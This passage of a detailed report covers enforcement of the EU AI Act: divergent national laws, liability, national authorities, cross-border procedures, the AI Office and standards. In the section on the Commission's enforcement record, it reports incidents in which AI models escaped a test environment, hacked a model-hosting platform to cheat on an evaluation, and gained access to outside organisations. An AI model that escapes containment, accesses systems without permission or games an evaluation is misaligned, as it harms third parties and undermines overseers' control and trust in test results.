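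All ten proposals would name authorities, define their powers and set out sanctions. If most national AI laws look like this, countries differ mainly in how they enforce the Act. But Cullen International was looking for laws that implement the Act, so its survey could easily have missed a rule on deepfakes in a copyright or criminal code. The survey also left out six member states.

*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, October 2026) maps a broader category, national AI laws and bills since 2021. More than half of them apply the Act. Schrepel concludes that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do. The figure only partly supports this, because the remaining measures, which could be nearly half of the total, do something else. Those measures matter more for the question of divergent rules, and because the count includes bills, it does not show how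 many of them became law.

*The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, uses data up to March 2026 to count the national laws in each of the 27 member states that were amended or otherwise affected because of four EU digital laws, including the AI Act. Together the four affected at least five laws in every country, with the highest numbers in Germany, France and the Czech Republic. The AI Act accounted for relatively few changes, which the study attributes to the Act's recent adoption. The study also found that countries had mostly added new legal concepts to existing law rather than altering the concepts they already had.

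Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello conclude that the EU's digital market is "legally integrated but operationally fragmented". Governments have focused mostly on powers to investigate and punish. For the AI Act, they have begun to set up market surveillance but have done little about fundamental rights assessments or civil society involvement.

The study's count is a better measure of disruption to national law than of divergence between countries. Germany may have to amend a dozen statutes to reach the same result as a country that amends one, because it already had more law on the subject. The most detailed evidence about enforcement comes from the EU's laws on online platforms, while the AI Act's national rules were still at an early stage. The study therefore gives good reason to expect uneven enforcement of the Act but does not demonstrate it.

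All three counts suggest that enforcement causes more divergence than differences in national rules do. Full harmonisation should produce this result for requirements on AI systems, and the Commission's objections to Italy's labels helped bring it about. National rules on the consequences of harm still differ.

### Liability, where the EU failed to agree

The AI Act does not say who must compensate someone harmed by an AI system. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. Victims could have asked a court to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If they proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court would in certain cases have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output, which the company could have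 rebutted. The directive would have set only minimum rules, so member states could have kept or adopted rules more favourable to claimants.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no foreseeable agreement. This leaves the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 as the only new EU-wide law on liability. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. National parliaments have to write the directive into their own law, but mostly cannot make its rules stricter or looser. They can still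 decide a few matters, such as whether a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss by themselves. If an AI system in an insulin pump gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient can rely on much the same rules in every member state. If the Estonian company's hiring program wrongly ranks a qualified applicant last, the directive does not apply, because the applicant has suffered no injury and lost no property. EU discrimination law may help against the employer, but a claim against the Estonian company depends on national law, which decides what the applicant must prove and which losses count.

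Italy has used this freedom to adopt a rule close to the one the EU abandoned. NT+ Diritto reports that under Decree 160/2026, courts presume a causal link between a breach and the damage. The decree does not add to providers' duties under the Act, but it makes a breach more expensive in Italy than in a country where the victim has to prove the link. Insurance is also a national matter. A draft of the Italian rules let victims claim directly from a company's insurer, but NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) notes that it did not require companies to buy insurance.

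## The national authorities that enforce the Act

A job applicant who thinks hiring software violates the AI Act will usually have to complain to a national authority, because the European Commission supervises only general-purpose models and certain systems. Governments had to appoint these national authorities by 2 August 2025, but most missed the deadline.

### Three kinds of authority

Market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on sale or in use. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, order corrections and impose penalties. They must accept complaints from any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach. A country may appoint several authorities, but one must be the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and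 other governments.

Notifying authorities work at an earlier stage. Some high-risk systems, mainly biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices, need an outside check before sale. Specialised testing and certification firms usually carry out these checks. The notifying authority approves and monitors the firms but does not test AI systems itself. An approved firm, called a notified body, must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

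Most fundamental rights authorities, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities, existed before the Act. They can obtain the documentation that the Act requires if they need it for their own work, but the Act gives them no power to fine. Governments only had to list them, and all 27 have done so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the appointments, counts one each in Hungary and Latvia, and 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

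The official text in the European Commission's *Article 70* requires market surveillance and notifying authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. Governments must also give them adequate money, equipment and infrastructure, and enough qualified staff who are permanently available. The independence requirement is looser than the "complete independence" required of data protection authorities under EU law. The stricter standard applies to supervisors of high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control and the courts, where governments must choose a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions.

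Recital 153 lets governments organise the work to suit their own administrations, but the Act also sets defaults. The authority that already inspects a product, such as a lift or a toy, normally inspects the AI in it, and financial supervisors normally cover AI in financial services. The European Commission's June 2025 letter to all member states, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, asked governments to justify any departure from these defaults. Governments therefore had the most freedom in choosing which authority would lead and which would cover uses with no obvious regulator, such as hiring and education.

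### One office, a minister or fifteen regulators

| Country | Market surveillance | Approval of certifiers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Same office | Designated |
| Spain | New AI agency, with sector authorities | Directorate-General for AI (proposed) | Draft law in June 2026 |
| Poland | New AI commission | Minister of Digitalisation | Passed by the lower house on 11 June 2026 |
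| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, with sector and state authorities | Mainly existing product authorities | In force since 29 July 2026 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Agency for Digital Italy | In force since 10 October 2025 |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | National Accreditation Authority | Government decree of 2025 |
| Finland | Existing sector authorities | Four bodies | In force since 1 January 2026 |
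| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Four bodies | Statutory instrument of 2025 |
| Netherlands | Ten sector authorities | The same ten | Draft law of April 2026 |

Cyprus has the simplest arrangement, a single office. This suits a country of about a million people, and a company there knows whom to ask. But the office has to understand credit scoring, exam software and medical devices. It also approves the certifiers whose work it may later have to question, so it needs to keep those two jobs separate.

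Spain set up its agency in 2023, before the Act was final. A specialised agency can gather scarce experts in one place and does not have to fit AI around older duties. The early start helped Spain less than it might have hoped, because the law dividing the work among its authorities was still a draft in June 2026. The agency also belongs to the digital ministry. Poland's new body, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI, will have to hire its staff from scratch, and its name suggests that it will promote the industry as well as police it.

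Italy relied on the technical expertise of its cybersecurity agency. The agency should be able to judge whether a system is secure and robust, but it has less obvious experience with problems such as a scoring program that disadvantages women. Italy also kept its authorities despite the Commission's doubts about their independence. Independence is a bigger problem in Hungary, which appointed a minister by decree. This was quick, but a minister can hardly be independent of a government that buys and uses AI, and could not meet the stricter standard for police and border systems.

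Finland and Ireland divided the work among regulators that already knew their sectors. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains that Ireland wanted specialised oversight in fields such as health care, transport, media and finance. Ireland's 15 bodies include the central bank, the railway regulator and two ministers.

Dividing enforcement among these regulators will probably cause confusion where their responsibilities overlap. An Irish job applicant who objects to a hiring program could reasonably complain to either the Workplace Relations Commission or the Data Protection Commission, and the two might judge the case differently. FoxxeLabs' *Ireland's 15-Authority Enforcement Model*, a company blog post, predicts conflicting guidance on borderline cases, though it cites no actual conflict. Ireland planned a National AI Office, due by 2 August 2026, to coordinate the regulators, lend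 them technical experts, serve as the single point of contact and promote the use of AI.

The Dutch draft has two coordinators, the Data Protection Authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure. Only the inspectorate would be the contact point. This gives both privacy and technical experts a leading role, but someone will have to settle disagreements between the two authorities.

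By April 2026, nine of the 19 countries in Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) had chosen their telecoms regulator for at least part of the enforcement. These regulators already employ engineers and are used to large technology companies. Data protection authorities have more experience with individual rights, but only some of the 14 national plans examined in Pinto's *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) gave them a role, usually in market surveillance.

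### The German division of labour

Germany's law is the most detailed example of a mixed design. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, is the main authority and coordinates the others. The agency says existing supervisors remain responsible for their own fields so that companies can deal with officials they know (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

Suppose the Estonian company from the earlier examples sells its hiring program in Germany. If a bank uses it, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible, because the financial supervisor BaFin covers only AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity. If a city council uses it, the responsible authority is one chosen by the city's federal state (Land). Up to 17 authorities could therefore examine the same product, although states may delegate the task to the Bundesnetzagentur. An applicant can always send a complaint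 to the Bundesnetzagentur, which will forward it and tell the applicant who is handling it.

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) creates a special chamber inside the agency for AI systems used by police, border authorities and courts. The chamber may not take instructions and must report to parliament every year. But its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, who otherwise run an authority that answers to a ministry. The chamber has no power over public bodies of the states, which employ most of Germany's police, and it may not review whether police met the legal conditions for using a system in a particular case.

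Germany could have given oversight of these systems to its data protection authorities, but it decided against making the federal data protection commissioner a market surveillance authority, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Federal and state data protection authorities still keep their existing powers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*.

The clause on taxes is harder to defend. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a federal tax authority of breaking the Act, it needs the finance ministry's consent to proceed. If the ministry does not consent by a deadline, it takes over the case itself, even though the tax authority belongs to its own administration.

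The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), gives unusually precise figures for what enforcement needs. Even in the EU's largest country, the lead authority, the Bundesnetzagentur, would get only 43 posts. The federal office for information security would get 13, a technical office for the security services eight, and the institute for occupational safety five. Running costs for all levels of government would be about €49 million a year, of which the states and municipalities would pay €33.1 million.

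The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, wanted more centralised supervision. In its comments on the bill, it asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in regulated products as well, which would presumably have saved the states money (Bundesrat, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). The final law left this task with the existing product authorities, and an attempt to send the law to the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The Bundestag nevertheless passed a resolution calling for uniform supervision and further work towards a "one-stop shop".

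### What the counts measure

Ten days before the deadline, 21 member states had not submitted an implementing law, and 13 had not announced their authorities, according to Pinto. Later counts show slow progress, but they are not all based on the same measure.

| Date | What the source counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | States that had announced authorities, at least in a draft | 14 of 27 |
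| September 2025 | Contact points on the Commission's list | 7 of 27 |
| March 2026 | Contact points on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
| 17 June 2026 | States with both market surveillance and notifying authorities | 9 of 27; 12 more had partial arrangements and 6 had none |
| 1 September 2026 | Individual bodies with a role under the Act | 72 in 30 countries |

The Commission lists only contact points, and it relies on governments to report them. In spring 2026 its entries for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were empty, though the Future of Life Institute considered all four countries complete. Three of the eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were provisional. Slovenia's entry was probably out of date, because its law had been in force since November 2025.

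Trackers also differ in when they count an authority as existing. Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory* separates authorities that a government has officially designated from those that appear only in a draft or an announcement. A tracker that counts both will report much faster progress. Counts of national laws are lower than counts of authorities because Ireland and Hungary appointed theirs without an act of parliament.

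The September figure comes from the database in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), which also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The database assigns a governance model to 28 of the 30 countries, including Austria, Belgium and Estonia, where the Future of Life Institute had found no appointed authority in June. The database is therefore better evidence of which designs governments prefer than of how many authorities can act. Two thirds of the countries spread the work over several regulators, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body. This classification is uncertain. Cabas Arráiz calls Germany and the Netherlands centralised because each has a prominent lead authority, while the Future of Life Institute calls the Dutch model decentralised.

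The most useful count of states with legally complete arrangements is the June count with Germany added, which gives ten of the 27. Poland may have since joined them, as its bill had only the later legislative stages left.

### Denmark's missing supervisor

Denmark is one of the nine states that the Future of Life Institute considers complete. Its Law 467 took effect on the deadline and named the Agency for Digital Government as notifying authority, coordinating market surveillance authority and contact point. The data protection authority and the court administration also supervise parts of the Act. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had still not appointed its supervisors.

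The two accounts probably describe different parts of the Act. When Law 467 took effect, the prohibitions were the main rules a national authority could enforce. The duties to label deepfakes and identify chatbots began to apply a year later, and the digital ministry told reporters that work on appointing supervisors was continuing. The previous government had introduced a second bill to set up this supervision, but it lapsed with the March 2026 election. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill in the next parliamentary year.

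Denmark had authorities, but apparently none with power over the new transparency rules. Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said that companies could not postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year and needed an authority that could advise them. A country that a tracker marks as complete may still be unable to enforce some of the rules that already apply.

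### Why governments were late

Elections explain some of the delay. Denmark's second bill lapsed because of an election. Germany's first draft dated from before the 2025 federal election, and the new cabinet adopted its own version only in February 2026, six months after the deadline.

Governments also had to decide who would do the work and who would pay. The dispute between Germany's federal government and its states is well documented, but ministries usually bargain in private. The finance ministry's right to take over tax cases may have come from such bargaining. Other countries had trouble with their bills. Pinto reports that most official opinions on a Romanian bill were negative, partly because it took no account of the AI Act. The Romanian government started again with a memorandum in March 2026.

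The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, three months after the deadline, so governments cannot have missed it because they were waiting for the amendment. The proposal probably made further delay easier to accept. It would postpone the high-risk rules and move some systems to the Commission's AI Office, so a parliament that legislated early risked having to revise its law. But governments still needed authorities to enforce the prohibitions, which already applied.

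In a June 2025 letter, the Commission asked every government that would be late to list the remaining steps, the expected date of adoption and any political circumstances that might affect that date. It also asked for a report on each authority's money and staff, including whether they were adequate.

If a government still fails to act, the Commission can bring infringement proceedings, which may end in the Court of Justice. In spring 2026 the Commission still described this only as a possibility. The process is also slow. The Court can fine a state in its first judgment for failing to notify the national law that implements a directive, but the AI Act is a regulation. The Commission would therefore normally have to win one case and then, if the state did not comply with the judgment, win a second before the state paid anything. The Commission also had to ask governments to hurry while the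 technical standards for the high-risk rules were late.

### Who can fine whom

The Act sets maximum fines but no minimums. Prohibited practices have their own maximum. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for giving authorities false or misleading information it is €7.5 million or 1%. The lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the higher to larger ones. If the Estonian company has a turnover of €5 million, it could be fined up to €150,000 for breaching the high-risk rules, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

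National law decides which authority investigates, whether that authority or a court imposes the fine, and what warnings or other measures are available. The penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and the authority must consider factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected. Two countries can follow these rules and still impose very different fines for similar conduct, because the Act sets maximum fines but no common scale below them.

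National law also decides whether public bodies can be fined. These bodies run many of the AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that decide on benefits or asylum. Data protection law gives governments the same choice, and they have chosen differently. Germany generally exempts its public authorities from data protection fines, while Ireland allows fines of up to €1 million. If governments repeat these choices for AI, a welfare office could be fined for a breach in one country and only ordered to stop in another.

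Fines imposed at EU level vary less between countries. Only the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions, and only the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models. A company that makes such a model therefore deals with one enforcer and one policy, while a company that sells a hiring program in all 27 countries is subject to each country's own penalty rules.

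### Local fit and unequal protection

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, argues for varied designs on the grounds that AI is too closely tied to the products and services that contain it for one authority to supervise it all. A medicines agency that has inspected insulin pumps for years is better placed to judge their software than a new AI agency. On this view, a government that forced all AI cases into one office would lose expertise it already had. The number in the title is far above Cabas Arráiz's 72 because CMS includes the many authorities that already inspect ordinary products.

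Pinto found that governments relied mainly on existing institutions. The number of regulators does not simply follow the size of the country, since Ireland and Finland each have fewer than six million people and chose many. This supports the claim that governments fitted the Act to the administration they already had. It does not show that the result works better, because using an existing regulator is also the cheapest choice.

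Critics worry about unequal protection. Marcelin notes researchers' concern that the Act's mostly national enforcement could be uneven. The European consumer organisation BEUC addressed the authorities' independence early, in its letter to member states, *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024). Some evidence already supports the worry. In June 2026, a worker in Finland who suspected an employer of using banned emotion recognition could complain to an authority with powers under the Act, while workers in Austria and Greece had the same right but no appointed market surveillance authority to complain to.

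It is less clear that companies will look for lenient states. A provider gains little by moving its head office if it still sells in strict countries, because the authorities there can examine the systems sold on their markets. Companies have more to gain from choosing where to get certified, because a certificate from a notified body in one member state is valid in all of them, and providers can usually choose the body. A country whose notifying authority supervises these bodies carelessly could therefore attract business from the whole EU. The risk is mostly limited to biometric systems and AI in products, since providers of most other high-risk systems certify their own.

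No one can yet test either argument on high-risk systems, because the main rules for them do not apply until December 2027. The gaps in appointments should shrink as the remaining laws pass. Differences in staffing, independence and willingness to fine a government office are likely to last longer, and a list of designated authorities will not show them.

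## How cases that cross borders are decided

A national authority can order an AI system off the market only in its own country, but companies sell the same system in many countries. The Act therefore uses a procedure from product safety law that can extend one authority's decision to the whole EU. The Act also assigns some cases to the AI Office in Brussels instead of national authorities.

### One hiring program in ten countries

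Suppose the Estonian company from the earlier examples launches a new hiring program in ten member states in early 2028, when the high-risk rules apply. The program runs on another firm's language model. A rejected applicant complains to the Portuguese authority that the program ranks older people lower.

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the first steps. The authority opens an evaluation if it has sufficient reason to think that the program endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It then checks the program against all the Act's requirements, not only the one in the complaint. Because age discrimination concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national equality body and work with it. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and if the company's documents and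 data and the authority's own tests have proved insufficient.

If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the program within at most 15 working days. EU product law normally gives the company at least ten working days to comment before such an order. If the authority thinks the breach extends beyond Portugal, it also tells the Commission and the other governments what it found and what it ordered. The company must correct the program in all ten countries. Many cases should end here, because a company that has repaired its program for Portugal gains little by selling the faulty version elsewhere.

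If the company does not comply, Portugal bans or restricts the program on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The notice must describe the program, its supply chain, the alleged breach and the company's arguments. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none objects, the Portuguese measure counts as justified and the other nine countries must also act against the program.

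Estonia's authority might object, perhaps because its own tests found no bias. The Commission must then consult Portugal and the company and decide who is right. Article 81 gives it six months from Portugal's notice, so an objection on the last day allowed leaves it about three months. If the Commission sides with Portugal, every member state must restrict the program; otherwise, Portugal must lift the ban.

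| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Time limit for banned practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Portuguese authority | None | None |
| Correction, withdrawal or recall | Company | 15 working days at most | Same |
| National ban and notice to other states | Portuguese authority | Notice "without undue delay" | Same |
| Objections | Other authorities, Commission | Three months from the notice | 30 days from the notice |
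| Decision on a disputed ban | Commission | Six months from the notice | 60 days from the notice |
| Restrictions in the other countries | Their authorities | "Without undue delay" | Same |

If everyone keeps to these time limits, a disputed case takes about seven months from the order to the Commission's decision, or about three months if it concerns a banned practice, such as emotion recognition at work.

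The 2026 amendment kept these time limits but changed how equality bodies and similar authorities obtain a company's documents under the Act. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must now ask the market surveillance authority, which has to get the documents for them without undue delay. They can still ask the company directly if another law gives them that power.

### Where the procedure can stall

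The evaluation could take longer than all the later steps together, since it has no deadline. The Portuguese authority may need information that the Estonian company does not have about the language model. Under Article 75, the authority can ask the AI Office for help once it has made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The Office has 30 days to reply, but it decides what information is relevant. The company may also argue that its program is not high-risk because it only prepares a human decision, and the authority would have to settle that first.

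Article 81 requires the Commission to decide within six months but does not state what happens if it fails to. The Commission's silence does not count as approval under Article 81, although it does under Article 114 TFEU. If the Commission missed its deadline, the program would presumably stay banned in Portugal and on sale in the other nine countries.

It is also unclear when those nine countries must act, because Article 79 requires authorities to restrict the system without undue delay but does not state when this duty begins. The natural reading is that it begins once the measure counts as justified, because otherwise the period for objections would have little purpose. Each country then needs an authority that can carry out the decision, but several countries had not appointed one by mid-2026.

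Other governments can object to a ban but not to a failure to act. If Portugal closes the case after a superficial correction, Austria cannot challenge that decision, but it can open its own evaluation because the program is also on sale there. It may then have to repeat much of the work. The procedure does not result in a common fine, although an authority must consider fines that others have already imposed for the same breach.

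Joint investigations could avoid some of this duplication. National authorities and the Commission may propose them for categories of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in at least two countries, and the AI Office helps coordinate them. But the Act gives no one the power to force an authority to take part.

### The AI Board

The authorities' main forum is the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 65* gives each member state one representative, who serves a three-year term that can be renewed once. One of the representatives chairs the Board. Adopting its rules of procedure takes the votes of two-thirds of the representatives, or 18 of the 27, regardless of the size of their countries. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Office still has some influence because it provides the secretariat and prepares the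 agenda.

The Board has two permanent sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for the authorities that approve certifiers. In the hiring case, Portugal and Estonia could use the first sub-group to compare their tests before either made a formal objection.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66* lists the Board's tasks, which include sharing expertise, bringing administrative practices closer together and advising the Commission on enforcement against model providers. The Board can also issue opinions on standards, on guidelines and on changes to the list of high-risk uses. Another of its tasks is to respond to warnings about general-purpose models from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects.

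None of these opinions is binding. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's view when it decides whether a code of practice is adequate, but it may disagree. The Board has no vote on whether Portugal's ban was justified. Marcelin cites researchers who consider the Board's role limited to advice and coordination. Its advice could still influence cases indirectly. For example, if nearly all the representatives agreed on how to test hiring software for age bias, an authority that used a weaker test would have to explain why.

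### Which cases belong to the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office has sole power over general-purpose models. The original Act also let it supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own model, but did not expressly exclude national authorities from these cases.

The 2026 amendment made the Office's power over such systems exclusive and extended it to systems built on a model from the same corporate group. The Office also gained exclusive power over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some systems that a company builds on its own group's model remain with national authorities:

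- AI related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- systems provided by law enforcement or border authorities
- systems that financial institutions provide in direct connection with financial services
- systems for the administration of justice

The exception for police and border authorities is narrow in practice. It covers systems that these authorities provide, and it matters only if they, or a body in the same group, also developed the underlying model, which few police forces will do. If a model developer sells its own program to the police, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the police. The exception is also carelessly worded, because it applies to systems that "fall under Article 74(6)", a paragraph that concerns only financial institutions. Read strictly,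 this would give police and border authorities no exception at all, which lawmakers can hardly have intended.

| Case | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|
| Hiring program built on another firm's model | National authorities |
| Hiring program that a model developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| The language model itself | AI Office |
| Shopping assistant within a very large online platform | AI Office |
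| Credit scoring program that a bank builds on its own model | National financial supervisor, as a rule |
| Diagnostic program that a model developer sells as a medical device | National authority for medical devices, as a rule |
| AI system that an EU institution puts into service | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The AI Office has exclusive power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A job applicant with a complaint about a model developer's hiring software may therefore need to go to both the AI Office, about the software's design, and a national authority, about the employer's use of it.

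Suppose the developer of the language model buys the Estonian company. The Portuguese authority can then no longer ban the hiring program under the Act. It can use Portugal's single point of contact to send the AI Office a request that names the company and explains the suspected breach. Within four months, the Office must either reply that it will act or explain why it will not. If it acts, it has no deadline for finishing the investigation.

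In such a case, the Office can demand information, enter business premises, question staff and seal records. A company may decline to answer a simple request for information, but the Office can fine it for a misleading answer and can make the request binding by decision. The company has a right to see the preliminary findings and to offer commitments, which the Office can make binding instead of finding a breach.

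The Office applies the same maximum fines as national authorities and can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

### Comparison with the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

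Ireland leads many of the largest cases because companies such as Meta and Google have their EU headquarters there. This has caused long delays. Activists filed complaints about advertising on Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, and Ireland adopted its final decisions at the end of 2022. Ireland had accepted Meta's main legal argument, but the Board overruled it, and the fines came to €390 million. In a case about WhatsApp, Ireland proposed a fine of €30–50 million and imposed €225 million after the Board intervened. Ireland also sued the Board for telling it to investigate Meta further, and lost in January 2025.

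Critics usually cite these cases as evidence that Ireland was slow and lenient. Ireland's defenders can reply that a small country had to investigate some of the world's largest companies, and that a rushed decision may not survive in court. The cases also show an advantage of the system, which is that the other authorities could force Ireland to be stricter. New procedural rules for the GDPR, which Marcelin mentions, will apply from April 2027. They generally give authorities 15 months to investigate, with extensions for complex cases.

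Enforcement under the AI Act does not depend on a company's home authority, so Portugal can act against the hiring program without waiting for Estonia. The Act also sets deadlines for objections and for the Commission's decision. But like the original GDPR, it sets no deadline for the first investigation and relies on national authorities with very different resources.

The Act is weaker than the GDPR in one respect, because the AI Board can only give advice, while the European Data Protection Board can overrule a lenient authority. This matters less for ordinary AI systems, since any country where a system is on sale can investigate it. But where the AI Office has exclusive power, it can become the same kind of bottleneck that Ireland was under the GDPR.

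In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it made changes. Italy did not have to wait for a lead authority under the GDPR because OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. Even where there is a lead authority, the GDPR lets other authorities take urgent measures for up to three months. Italy could not take similar action against OpenAI under the AI Act, because OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models. Italy would have to ask the AI Office and perhaps wait four months for a reply, although its data protection authority would keep its powers under the GDPR.

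### The Commission's enforcement record since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a large provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. That is fewer than Germany planned for its lead authority alone, though the AI Office has other units.

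Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Office would gain 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), by the Czech site AI Founders. The site expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints rather than check companies systematically. The 2026 amendment commits to "adequate resources" for the Office but gives no number and leaves the funding to the EU's budget procedure.

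The Office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even so, by October the Commission still faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported.

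The first major test concerns two incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Stan, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in another firm's software and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the requests in Dublin. She said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

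Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU.

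Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the two incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc mentions the opposing argument that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Act's recitals, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life cycle. Whether the Act applies may therefore depend largely on whether the models were already on the EU market. If the exemption covers both incidents, the Commission will have little power under the Act over a model until its developer releases it, even if the model has already harmed other companies.

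### Central or national enforcement

The 2026 amendment justifies the Office's wider role by the need for coherent supervision and the reach of the largest platforms. The case for central enforcement is strongest for models. A model is usually the same in every member state, so 27 separate national evaluations would waste scarce experts' time and might produce conflicting orders. A single enforcer can also examine a model together with the products its developer builds on it.

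Supporters of national enforcement can point out that harm from AI systems often depends on local circumstances. A Portuguese labour inspector knows national employment law, can read a rejected job applicant's documents and can visit the employer. If one national authority neglects a problem, another can still act in its own market. But when the AI Office declines a case within its exclusive power, no other authority can act against the provider under the Act.

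Independence is another reason for caution. National authorities must be independent, but the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates with foreign governments. McNeil notes that large EU fines on American technology companies had already irritated President Trump. A trade dispute could therefore affect the Commission's willingness to fine an American developer. But governments that host or buy from such companies may also pressure their own authorities.

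Central enforcement is better for general-purpose models if the Office gets enough staff. The Office's exclusive power over systems that developers build on their own models is harder to defend, because a hiring program does the same harm whoever made the underlying model. Lawmakers could have given the Office the first right to these cases and let national authorities act if it declined or missed the four-month deadline.

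## Technical standards and national test programmes

The Portuguese and Estonian authorities could both test the same hiring program carefully and still disagree about it, because Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness without specifying a number or method. The EU's two main ways to narrow such differences are technical standards, which set out in detail what a provider should do, and regulatory sandboxes, which let a provider try out a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. By late 2026 only one of the standards was ready, and member states still had until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

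### From essential requirements to standards

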